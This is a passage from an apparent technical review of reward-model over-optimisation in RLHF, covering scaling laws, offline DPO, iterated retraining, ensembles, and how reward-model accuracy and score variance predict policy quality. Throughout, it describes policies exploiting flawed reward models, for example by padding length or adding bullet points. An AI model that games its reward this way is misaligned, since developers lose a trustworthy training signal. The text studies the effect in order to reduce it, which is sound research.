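Larger reward models were harder to exploit. With the amount of training data fixed, $b$ fell smoothly as the reward model grew, and for reinforcement learning $a$ hardly changed. On the best-of-$n$ curve, halving $b$ with $a$ fixed would double the highest reward that optimisation can reach.

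More comparisons also helped, though Gao and colleagues found no equally simple rule for them. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold reward substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times instead of once didn't improve it.

A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, since it started from a higher level. Despite the difference in size, both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same for both.

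A KL penalty acted like early stopping. It kept the policy from moving as far, but at any given distance the gold reward was no higher than without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

Random noise in the scores can't explain why the true reward eventually falls. Suppose the score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Among responses with a given score, the average true reward is then

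$$\mathbb{E}[\text{true}\mid\text{score}] = \mathbb{E}[\text{true}] + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}\,\big(\text{score}-\mathbb{E}[\text{score}]\big)$$

If the noise varies as much as the true reward does, half of every gain in score is a gain in true reward. The true reward rises with the score, but more slowly. It falls only if the errors get worse as the policy moves. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training pairs, a reward model may learn to reward length without limit, even after extra length stops helping. Gao and colleagues associate ordinary noise with a lower $a$, and failures outside the training data with $b$.

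### How far a set of comparisons can take a policy

Gao and colleagues did not settle how the best KL divergence depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derived a rule for this in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* and tested it on newer models.

In their theory, the true reward of every possible response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all responses are relevant to any one prompt. If the training set has $M$ comparisons and the policy can move by a KL divergence of at most $K$, the average gain in true reward is at most

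$$\Delta \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The $M$ comparisons include at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ suit a given prompt. The best of $N$ draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the average. Setting $N = 2pM$ therefore limits how good a response the comparisons can help the policy find. The KL limit is similar, because moving the policy by a KL divergence of $K$ allows about as much selection as picking the best of $e^K$ responses. The smaller of the two limits applies. Aouad and colleagues also constructed cases that come within a constant factor of this bound.

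If $pM$ is 100, the comparisons limit the gain to 3.3 standard deviations, and KL divergence beyond about 5.3 is wasted or harmful. With 100 times as many comparisons, these limits rise only to 4.5 standard deviations and a divergence of 9.9.

A gold reward model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 pairs of responses from Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Aouad and colleagues trained proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on these pairs, then measured the gold reward of the best of up to 8,192 responses to new prompts. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of training pairs, explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, while a straight line in $M$ explained 57.1%. A curve in $\log M$ explained almost as much, at 99.0%, but $\sqrt{\log M}$ did better in the tests with the two larger proxies. The pattern held, with a slightly looser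 fit, when random noise changed a third of the labels.

These results support the slow growth with data, but Aouad and colleagues never trained a policy. They selected or reweighted responses from a fixed policy, in one case to approximate the optimum of the usual RLHF objective. The theory also assumes that learning about one response reveals nothing about others, so $p$ alone has to represent the reward model's ability to generalise.

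The bound applies only if the choice of pairs doesn't depend on earlier labels. Labelling an improved policy's responses breaks that condition, because the earlier labels shaped the policy. The slow growth therefore applies to collecting more comparisons of the same kind, and the bound doesn't establish whether comparisons from a newer policy are more useful.

### Over-optimisation in offline training

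Offline methods have the same problem, even though they don't use a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and a third offline loss, SLiC, each at seven regularisation strengths, and had GPT-4 compare the results with summaries from the dataset.

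With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Runs with weak regularisation often did best after a quarter of their first pass through the data. The smallest model over-optimised almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO. Correcting for length didn't remove the over-optimisation, so the policies were exploiting more than a preference for long summaries.

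The 2022 reinforcement learning curve also fit these win rates, with about half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$ fit about as well, so these win rates are not evidence for the 2022 formula in particular. The offline policy in the 2026 summarisation runs by Kim, Yun and colleagues followed the same pattern.

In offline training, the policy can drift towards bad responses even when no reward model overrates them, because the DPO loss hardly constrains responses outside the data, as Xu and colleagues showed with an example. Online training generates the responses that need checking, but freezing the reward model leaves its errors on them uncorrected.

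### When the gap stays small, and when online training gains nothing

The reward model's score doesn't always diverge from the true reward during training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on questions with known answers. The reward was a judge model's estimate of the probability that each answer was correct. The paper also checked all 25,600 samples in each run against an answer key that the judge never saw. The average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy, and the gap stayed flat throughout training. Responses grew longer, but this didn't raise their reward.

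This shows that a reward can stay accurate while the policy changes. But the case is favourable, because a question with one correct answer probably offers fewer ways to fool a judge than open-ended chat. The runs were also fairly short.

Over-optimisation may explain why online DPO did worse than offline DPO in *CroCo*, but the evidence is thin. The policy was EuroLLM-9B, a multilingual model. The reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, also started from a multilingual model but had learned preferences only from English data. Offline DPO raised the average score on seven Danish tasks by 0.6 points from a baseline of 65.0, and online DPO did not match that gain.

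*CroCo* gives as the cause a feedback loop that works like the three-response example, but didn't test this explanation separately. A test would check whether the online policy's responses kept scoring higher while an independent measure of their quality fell. The Danish tasks cover skills such as reading comprehension and general knowledge, so a flat result there could also mean that the noisier online training taught the policy very little.

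Online training also had fewer responses to choose from. It drew 16 per prompt to save compute, while the study's main offline pipeline drew 64 and used the best as the winner. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 64 is about 2.3 standard deviations above the average and the best of 16 about 1.8, so the online winners were probably weaker.

*CroCo* calls the result suggestive, since it covers one online method in one language. Danish may also be atypical. In the multilingual runs, EuroLLM-9B did worse in five of the seven languages when trained on another model's responses instead of its own, but in Danish it gained more from the other model's responses (1.7 points against 1.1). *CroCo* also cites Pan and colleagues' proof that online DPO amounts to imitation, but that proof assumes the preferred responses are fixed, and the online method tested here was adapted from one in which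 the policy writes both responses.

### Labelling the new responses

The most direct way to repair the reward model is to have people compare responses from the improved policy and then retrain it on those comparisons. Suppose the policy in the three-response example has reached the optimum at $\beta=0.5$. A hundred pairs from this policy contain about 52 exploiting responses, compared with about two in a hundred pairs from the reference policy. A policy that has started to exploit the reward model is therefore a very good source of comparisons for correcting it.

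If retraining on the new labels lowers the score of exploiting responses to their true reward of −1, the developer can start again from the reference policy and optimise harder. At $\beta=1/3$, the mean true reward is then 0.67 instead of −0.33.

Gao and colleagues used their curve to predict the benefit of repeating this. They assumed that $a$ and $b$ stay the same after each retraining and that the distances $d$ covered in successive rounds add up. If $k$ rounds each cover a distance of $d/k$, the final gold reward is

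$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,\big(a - b\log d + b\log k\big)$$

Using $k$ rounds gains $b\,d\log k$ over a single round covering the same distance. The second round adds about $0.69\,bd$, the third $0.41\,bd$ and the fourth $0.29\,bd$, so returns diminish quickly. Retraining doesn't remove the loss from ordinary noise, which is part of $a$.

### What to carry from one round to the next

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran this procedure for four rounds. In each round, the latest policy generated two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters picked the better one. They trained a new proxy on these comparisons, then used PPO to train the policy against it for 6,000 steps. The policy had 410 million parameters and the proxies had 70 million, or 160 million in some runs. The KL penalty was very weak,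 so it did little to prevent over-optimisation.

After the first round, the gold reward collapsed below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergences if each round restarted from the supervised policy. The proxy and gold scores also moved closer together each round.

Wolf and colleagues compared training the proxy on only the newest 1,000 comparisons, on a fixed-size sample from all rounds, and on everything collected so far. Training on everything gave the highest gold reward, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200.

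With the other two options, the proxy's training set stayed the same size in every round, yet both did much better than the first round and avoided its collapse. So the improvement can't come only from training on more comparisons. It seems to matter that the comparisons cover responses from a later policy. Holding the size fixed is an imperfect control, since earlier labels had shaped the policy that generated the newest responses.

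Restarting the policy from the supervised model in every round was the most reliable choice. When training continued from the latest policy, the policy over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered. Its responses became less varied, and its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though each round used a new reward model. Starting from a point between the previous round's initial and final weights gave steady improvement, but runs that had over-optimised badly still did not recover.

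For most methods, the gains became small after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four. Wolf and colleagues compared the whole distribution of proxy scores with that of gold scores, since averages can hide errors among the highest-scoring responses. In every round, the two distributions first became more alike as the policy approached the one that had generated the latest comparison data, then diverged as it moved further. A retrained reward model is most accurate around the responses it has just learned from, and the next policy soon produces different ones.

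This agrees with the 2022 prediction of diminishing returns but doesn't confirm its formula, which assumes that each round continues from where the last one stopped. The most successful runs went back to the start instead.

The procedure takes a lot of labels, compute and time. Four rounds need four times as many labels as one. If the reward model trains on all the comparisons so far, each round takes more compute than the last, and four rounds process ten batches of comparisons, compared with four if it trains only on the newest. Restarting the policy requires a full PPO run every round and throws away most of the previous one. When people supply the labels, each round also has to wait for them.

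These experiments used small models and a simulated labeller. Policies over-optimise less against larger reward models, so the best choices could differ for larger models. Moving from 70 to 160 million parameters in these experiments already made some of the weaker options much more competitive.

### Refitting the policy against a fixed scorer

Dong and colleagues published a widely used recipe for repeated rounds in 2024, but it leaves out part of the repair because it never retrains the reward model. They couldn't afford human labels during training, so they trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on a broad mix of public preference data and used it in place of people. Each round refits the DPO policy, and with it the policy's implicit reward.

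Each of the three rounds uses 20,000 prompts. The policy writes several responses to each prompt, using two sampling temperatures for variety, and the responses that the reward model scores highest and lowest form a pair. DPO then trains the policy for two passes over the accumulated pairs, always with the supervised model as the reference.

| Training | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 10.2 | 5.6 |
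| Offline DPO | 22.5 | 22.4 |
| Iterative DPO | 31.3 | 29.1 |
| Iterative DPO with a length penalty | 38.1 | 22.1 |
| Iterative DPO with another reward model, UltraRM-13B | 20.7 | 24.3 |

Iterative DPO beat offline DPO by 8.8 points on AlpacaEval and 6.7 on Arena-Hard. New preference pairs can correct the implicit reward wherever the policy has moved away from its earlier data, but not the fixed reward model that labels them, whose errors end up in the labels.

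A poorer reward model can remove the whole gain from fresh samples on a benchmark. UltraRM-13B's scores had an average correlation of 0.19 with response length, compared with 0.06 for the reward model that Dong and colleagues trained, and the policy trained with it wrote longer responses. After three rounds, that policy scored below offline DPO on AlpacaEval, which corrects for length. It still scored slightly above offline DPO on Arena-Hard, but Dong and colleagues suspect that long answers have an advantage there, which may have hidden the loss.

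Even the better reward model encouraged long responses. Subtracting a small penalty for each character cut the average length by about 42%. This raised the AlpacaEval score by 6.8 points but lowered the Arena-Hard score by 7.0, so it's hard to tell from these scores whether the responses improved. Other settings reached 44.8 on AlpacaEval, but the policy then did much worse on academic tests. Dong and colleagues chose which model to present by having people judge answers to randomly sampled prompts.

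Dong and colleagues started each round from the previous round's policy. This halved the training time, and they saw no loss of performance, whereas the same shortcut ruined the runs of Wolf and colleagues. One likely reason is that Dong and colleagues kept the original supervised model as the reference policy, from which the policy's movement is measured, while Wolf and colleagues reset the reference at the start of each round, so the policy could drift further each time. Dong and colleagues' use of DPO and a much larger reward model may also have helped.

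More recent work updates the reward model far more often. Asghari and colleagues refit theirs on new simulated choices after every batch. They also tried using the choices to update the policy directly. The best version of this improved on their baseline with frozen labels but fell well short of the version with a reward model. Refitting a separate reward model therefore seems worthwhile when new labels are available, at least with a simulated labeller. It doesn't guarantee stable training, since earlier online algorithms still collapsed after some number of batches until Asghari and colleagues changed the policy update.

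### Refitting without new labels

Some methods adapt the reward model to the new policy using only the old comparisons. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives more weight to comparisons whose responses the policy has become more likely to write. In the three-response example, an exploiting response would count about 60 times as much at $\beta=1/3$ as it did at the start. The reward model must then fit those responses well, even if it fits ordinary ones worse.

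Retraining after every few policy updates was enough to improve clearly on standard methods in summarisation and chat. The method requires the probability that the supervised policy assigned to each response, so it doesn't suit datasets from unknown models. It also can't help with an exploit that never appears in the old comparisons, because reweighting them adds no new judgements.

*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) trains the reward model on new, unlabelled responses from the policy. The reward model scores a group of responses, drops the ambiguous ones, and learns to separate the rest more sharply into good and bad. This may reduce noise, but if the reward model confidently overrates a response that exploits it, it will train on that response as a good example. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* instead gives the reward model access to the policy's internal states. These states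 were similar across over-optimised responses and different from those in normal responses. That could help detect a known kind of exploit, but people still have to decide which responses are bad.

### Ensembles and pessimistic scores

Another approach is to trust high scores less when the reward model might be wrong. Researchers train an ensemble of reward models and treat disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. The policy can then optimise their average score or, more pessimistically, their lowest score. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested this approach with a gold reward model in place of people.

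Suppose three reward models score the exploiting response 2, 2 and −1, and agree on the others. At $\beta=1/3$, optimising the average gives a mean true reward of 0.55 and optimising the minimum gives 0.67, compared with −0.33 for a single reward model with the error. Neither method helps if all three models make the same mistake, which may well happen when they are trained on the same comparisons from similar starting points.

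Pessimism has some theoretical support. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Zhu and colleagues that a policy trained on the best-fitting reward can fail where a pessimistic version succeeds, provided the data cover the responses of a good policy. But pessimism discourages the policy from trying unfamiliar responses that might be excellent, while active exploration is meant to encourage this.

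Wolf and colleagues built their ensemble from the reward models of all the rounds so far. Averaging the models' scores was no better than using the newest model alone, and averaging their weights into a single model made little difference. With 70-million-parameter reward models, none of these combinations matched one model trained on all the comparisons. With 160 million parameters, taking the average or minimum score worked much better and came close to matching that single model by the fourth round. An ensemble also has to run all its reward models on every sampled response, so policy training needs more computation with each round.

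## Which properties of a reward model predict a better policy

Retraining and ensembles can improve a reward model, but a developer also has to choose one to start with, ideally before a full online training run. Public benchmarks rank reward models by how often they agree with known preferences, but the top-ranked model often fails to produce the best policy. One reason is that benchmarks use responses from models other than the policy being trained. Another is that a reward model can rank responses correctly and still give the policy too weak a signal to learn from.

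### Accuracy depends on whose responses are in the test

Most benchmarks report pairwise accuracy, the share of response pairs that the reward model $r$ puts in the same order as the true reward $r^*$:

$$\mathrm{acc}_{D}(r)=P_{(y,y')\sim D}\Big[\operatorname{sign}\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)=\operatorname{sign}\big(r^*(x,y)-r^*(x,y')\big)\Big]$$

Random guessing gives 50% accuracy. The source of the pairs, $D$, matters a great deal. Off-policy accuracy is measured on pairs from a fixed collection, usually written by many different models, while on-policy accuracy is measured on pairs written by the policy about to be trained. During online training, the reward model scores only the policy's own responses, so on-policy accuracy is more relevant.

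A reward model's accuracy on a public dataset can differ greatly from its accuracy on the policy's own responses. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one reward model that correctly ranked 76% of pairs from a public dataset but only 59% of pairs from the policy. Some drop is expected, because two responses from the same policy are often similar, which makes them harder to rank.

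### How far apart the scores are

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO and GRPO also use their size. In the simplest case, where each response has its own adjustable weight $s(y)$ and its probability is proportional to $e^{s(y)}$, training changes the weight at the rate

$$\frac{d s(y)}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's average score. A response gains weight quickly if the policy already writes it often and it scores well above average.

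Suppose a policy writes three responses equally often, and compare two reward models:

| | Worst response | Middle response | Best response | Pairs ranked correctly | Push on the best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed scores | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 3 of 3 | 0.0033 |
| Spread-out scores | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 2 of 3 | 0.21 |

The spread-out reward model ranks the two poorer responses in the wrong order, but it pushes the policy toward the best response about 60 times as strongly. With a KL penalty coefficient of $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy produces the best response more than 99.9% of the time under the spread-out scores but only 37% of the time under the compressed scores, barely more than the initial policy's 33%.

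Razin and colleagues measure this difference by the reward variance, which is half the average squared gap between the scores of two responses sampled from the policy:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

It is about 0.00007 for the compressed scores and 0.20 for the spread-out ones. They proved that the training time $t$ needed to raise the average reward on a prompt by a given amount satisfies

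$$t \;\ge\; c\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[r(x,y)\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

where the average is over the training prompts and $c$ depends on the size of the improvement, the KL penalty, the length of the responses and the network. The bound holds for the true reward as well as the reward model's own score. When the variance is small, the gradient is close to zero. Razin and colleagues showed that the higher derivatives are small too, so the gradient can't grow quickly once training starts.

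Cutting the variance to a thousandth makes the minimum training time ten times longer. In the example, the variances differ by a factor of about 3,000, so the minimum is about 14 times longer for the compressed scores. These minimums are only lower bounds, and actual training can take longer.

*MMR1* (2025), which trains models to reason about images and text, proves that the expected improvement under a basic policy-gradient method is at least proportional to the variance of the prompt's rewards. But that improvement is in the reward used for training, which may be wrong, so high variance doesn't guarantee progress on the true reward.

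Two further theorems by Razin and colleagues show that accuracy alone does not guarantee fast learning. If each response has its own adjustable weight, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily longer to raise the true reward than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. The inaccurate model only has to score one excellent response far above all the others, and can misrank the rest. The best reward model also depends on the policy. If a reward model gives high scores to just one good response, a policy that sometimes writes that response will learn quickly, while one that almost never writes it will get nearly constant scores and learn slowly.

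Methods that use only the ranking avoid the problem. Best-of-$n$ sampling keeps the top-scoring response whether the margin is 0.01 or 1, and Razin and colleagues proved that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. Online DPO in its usual form should also be less sensitive to the spread of scores, since it uses them only to choose each pair.

### What normalisation does and doesn't fix

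The simplest remedy for compressed scores is to multiply them by a constant. Multiplying by 10 raises the variance 100-fold, so variances are only comparable between reward models on the same scale. Razin and colleagues rescaled their reward models for this reason. A single constant doesn't help, however, if a reward model's scores vary widely between prompts but hardly at all between responses to the same prompt.

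GRPO does rescale within each prompt, because it usually divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The best response in the example then has an advantage of 1.22 under the compressed scores and 1.41 under the spread-out ones, so the 60-fold difference almost disappears. The compressed scores, which rank every pair correctly, are now the better training signal.

That works because the example contains no noise. Normalisation can restore the size of a signal, but it can't improve the signal's ratio to the noise. Suppose eight responses are equally good, but a judge's scores for them vary by about 0.01 around 0.95. Dividing by 0.01 turns this noise into advantages of about 1, as large as those in a group where some answers are right and others wrong.

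*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) shows how standardising rewards affects evolution strategies, a method that tries random changes to a model's weights and applies their reward-weighted average. The squares of the standardised rewards always add up to the same total, so even when the reward doesn't depend on the weights, each update is a random step of the usual size, and these steps accumulate. The proof doesn't cover GRPO, but the squares of GRPO's standardised advantages also add up to a fixed total.

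Compressed scores also occur in real training. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined scores from several judges late in training, using eight groups of four responses for each judge. One judge with 8 billion parameters was very accurate on a fixed set of responses but gave nearly constant scores within every group. A judge of the same type with 1.7 billion parameters gave more varied scores and trained the best policy in the comparison. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since another 8-billion-parameter judge, which wrote out its verdicts, also gave varied scores. The sample of scores is tiny, and the final test had only 100 prompts.

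Changing the question put to the judge can spread rewards more widely. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), scoring responses one at a time squeezed each group into about a quarter of the reward range. Asking the judge to compare each response with a fixed "anchor" response, on a five-level scale from strongly worse to strongly better, worked better. Turning the judge's preference probabilities into finer scores erred in the opposite direction, giving close to the maximum reward to responses that were only marginally better or no better.

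Some groups contain little to learn from under any scoring method. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, the improved reward tracked the policy's true accuracy about twice as closely as a more conventional judge did, but only part of this advantage carried over to the policy. In some groups, both rewards gave almost no usable signal.

### Accuracy and spread in real training runs

Razin and colleagues tested their theory on a supervised fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, using ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, as the true reward. They trained five reward models on preference pairs labelled by ArmoRM and varied the share of pairs generated by the policy. The rest came from UltraFeedback. They also made an artificial reward model by moving ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order.

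| Reward used for training | Variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM with squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM (the true reward) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the policy's own responses raised both on-policy accuracy and variance, probably because the reward model had to learn to distinguish between similar responses. An off-policy benchmark would have ranked the five trained models in nearly the opposite order.

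The policies then trained for six passes over the prompts with RLOO, a simpler relative of PPO that compares each response's score with the average of the other samples. The squeezed ArmoRM raised the true reward much more slowly than the less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes, one of the learned reward models even produced a higher true reward than ArmoRM itself, although ArmoRM defined the true reward. That lead disappeared with longer training, as the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned reward models and sometimes fell. Policies trained with more accurate reward models also tended to reach a given true reward with less KL divergence.

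After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with on-policy accuracy, and −0.51 with off-policy accuracy. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These figures come from a handful of reward models, and the negative correlations are largely due to the artificial one, which has perfect accuracy but very low variance. Razin and colleagues say the relationship between accuracy and reward can be quite different with other reward models.

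A second experiment used four public reward models and several policies from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in its own score, but not in the true reward, because it was inaccurate. The most accurate reward model wasn't reliably the best either, and the best one depended on the policy. A reward model evidently needs enough accuracy and enough variance, and neither property alone gives a dependable ranking.

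Training the reward model on the policy's own responses also helped in *Chasing the Tail* (2025), which trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO. The policy's win rate was 26.8% with a reward model trained on pairs of its own responses, 22.4% with one trained on pairs from the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 30.7% with one trained on both. On HealthBench, a more objective test of medical answers, training on both brought no gain over on-policy pairs alone (0.303 against 0.304). GPT-4.1 both labelled the pairs and judged the win rates, so the extra data may have taught the policy to match GPT-4.1's preferences.

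### Early evidence that better reward models bring small gains

Ivison and colleagues had already found in 2024 that large improvements in a reward model could leave the policy almost unchanged. They first compared PPO with DPO on five preference datasets, giving both methods the same labelled pairs and the same starting model, Tülu 2 13B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2.

PPO had a higher average than DPO on all five datasets, by between 0.1 points (on HH-RLHF, a set of human comparisons) and 1.2 points (on UltraFeedback and Chatbot Arena). It scored 2.9 points higher than DPO in coding, 2.3 higher in safety and 1.3 higher in reasoning, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. PPO policies were much more likely to write out their reasoning on maths problems, which may explain part of the gain. The dataset mattered far more than the algorithm. Across all 14 datasets studied, DPO's average ranged from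 51.5 to 61.0, compared with a starting score of 56.8.

They then compared four reward models, with 13 or 70 billion parameters, trained either on UltraFeedback alone or on a larger mixture of datasets. They measured the reward models' accuracy on RewardBench, a widely used benchmark. For the best-of-16 scores, each reward model chose from the same samples. The remaining columns describe the policies after PPO, including their accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

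| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 | GSM8K | AlpacaEval 2 | Policy average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 53.0 | 26.1 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 58.3 | 51.0 | 25.7 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 58.0 | 26.7 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 60.6 | 51.5 | 31.6 | 61.8 |

The 13B mixture reward model scored highest on RewardBench, almost 19 points above the 13B UltraFeedback model, but the policy it trained had the lowest average. The reward model that scored highest on the best-of-16 test also trained the best policy. However, enlarging the UltraFeedback reward model from 13 to 70 billion parameters raised the policy's average by only 0.6 points, mostly through a five-point gain in maths.

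The larger model also kept working well with a weaker KL penalty. This agrees with the earlier finding by Gao and colleagues that larger reward models are harder to exploit.

The choice of prompts also mattered. PPO doesn't need labelled prompts, so a developer can choose ones that suit a particular goal. With prompts from the GSM8K training set, a 70B reward model raised the policy's GSM8K score from 46% to 62%. The 13B UltraFeedback reward model did worse with any prompts other than UltraFeedback's, perhaps because its scores generalised poorly to unfamiliar questions.

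The clearest failure came with a newer policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. PPO with the 70B UltraFeedback reward model raised its average from 61.3 to 65.8, ahead of DPO's 64.1. When Ivison and colleagues replaced part of the prompt set with maths and coding prompts, the average was 58.9, below its level before PPO. The reasoning score fell from 60.8 to 40.6, although the new prompts should have improved it. The same change had lowered the older 13B policy's score by only 0.4 points. The Llama 3 result comes from one run, and the cause of the drop is unknown. The reward model may have scored the new kinds of response inaccurately, or the update may have become unstable for some other reason.

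### A harder benchmark, and the match with the policy

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a harder test in *REWARDBENCH 2*, partly to see whether a better benchmark would predict the results of training. It has 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Leading reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench.

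The new benchmark predicts best-of-$n$ results well. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among the same 16 responses to each test question. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the performance of the responses they chose.

For PPO, the relationship was much weaker. They trained Tülu 3 8B SFT, a supervised model with an average score of 54.1, against 17 reward models. Very poor reward models gave poor policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark gave about equally good ones, with average scores close to the 60.3 that DPO reached with the same preference data. The best PPO policy did slightly better than DPO.

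Part of this plateau may arise because they reported the best checkpoint for each reward model across various settings, which hides any later decline. A weak reward model whose policy peaks early and then collapses could look as good as one that stays reliable throughout training.

Some reward models with high benchmark scores did much worse, and these didn't match the policy's training. In one case, the reward model started from Llama 3.1 Instruct while the policy was a Tülu model. Both descend from the same pre-trained Llama 3.1 model, so they differed only in their later fine-tuning. This mismatch had the largest effect, and the policy often hardly improved. Changing the KL penalty didn't remove the gap. In the other case, the prompts differed, because the reward model was trained on one collection of preference data and PPO used prompts from another. This could also help explain why Ivison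 and colleagues' mixed-prompt run failed.

It isn't clear why a shared starting point should matter so much. A reward model that starts from the policy's own checkpoint may represent the policy's responses more usefully, but Malik and colleagues didn't test this explanation. The rule can't be absolute, because *VRM* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model from Qwen3-4B and used it successfully with PPO on a policy from the older Qwen2.5 family. Still, a poor match could also explain why online DPO did worse than offline DPO in the *CroCo* experiment, which paired a EuroLLM policy with a reward model built on Qwen3.

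### Some mistakes matter more than others

Accuracy weights all misranked pairs equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies which reward-model errors hold a policy back. It shares some authors with the work of Razin and colleagues and uses a similar theory.

The well-known harmful error is giving a bad response the highest score. A wrong score for a poor response usually does little damage if it is still below the policy's average, because training then makes the response less likely. An error on a response that the policy almost never writes also usually has a negligible effect, at least for a while. The proof of this last claim requires the response to be exponentially rarer the longer training runs, so it doesn't rule out the policy slowly discovering an exploit.

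More surprisingly, an error in the reward model can help training. Suppose an excellent response has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 30%, and the remaining probability is spread over many bad responses with a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.44. By the rule above, the mediocre response gains weight at a rate of 0.37 and the excellent one at 0.014. This difference is large enough that the excellent response becomes less likely at first. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre response −1, that response no longer gains weight, and the excellent one becomes more likely from the start.

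Shang and colleagues proved that the delay can be arbitrarily long when the excellent response is rare enough. By the same logic, a bad response with a middling score can slow training even if it never gets the top score.

The effect also appeared in a real model, Qwen3-1.7B, which had to follow two formatting instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier at the start, giving half the reward for following either one could lead the model to learn only the easy one. Rewarding it only for following both could teach it both. Partial credit did no harm when the two instructions were about equally easy, and in some cases it worked better than all-or-nothing rewards.

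Shang and colleagues used these ideas to define a harm-aware accuracy, which doesn't count a misranked pair as an error if the rejected response still scores below the policy's average. To test it, they trained four policies with 1 to 3 billion parameters against each of 13 reward models, again with ArmoRM as the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did. But for every version of accuracy, the correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4, and in some settings it was negative. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted the gain much less well than accuracy on the prompts used for training.

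### Whether the judge has the right reasons

More reward models now write out an explanation before giving a verdict, so their reasons can be checked. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found two such judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, with almost the same accuracy on three benchmarks (87.9 and 88.5 on RewardBench 2, for example). They used each to train a Qwen3-8B policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

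The judges sometimes reached the right verdict for a bad reason, such as preferring a sympathetic reply because it used bullet points. A policy trained with such a judge can learn to add bullet points without becoming more sympathetic. On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had an unsound explanation, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's.

Across the judges Lai and colleagues tested, ordinary accuracy correlated with the quality of the trained policy at 0.22 to 0.38. When a verdict counted as correct only if its explanation was also sound, the correlation rose to between 0.92 and 0.96. But there were only about seven judges, several of which they had trained themselves, and one very poor policy can strongly affect a correlation in such a small sample. The measure also relies on Gemini 3 Pro to write the reference explanations and to check the judges' explanations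 against them.

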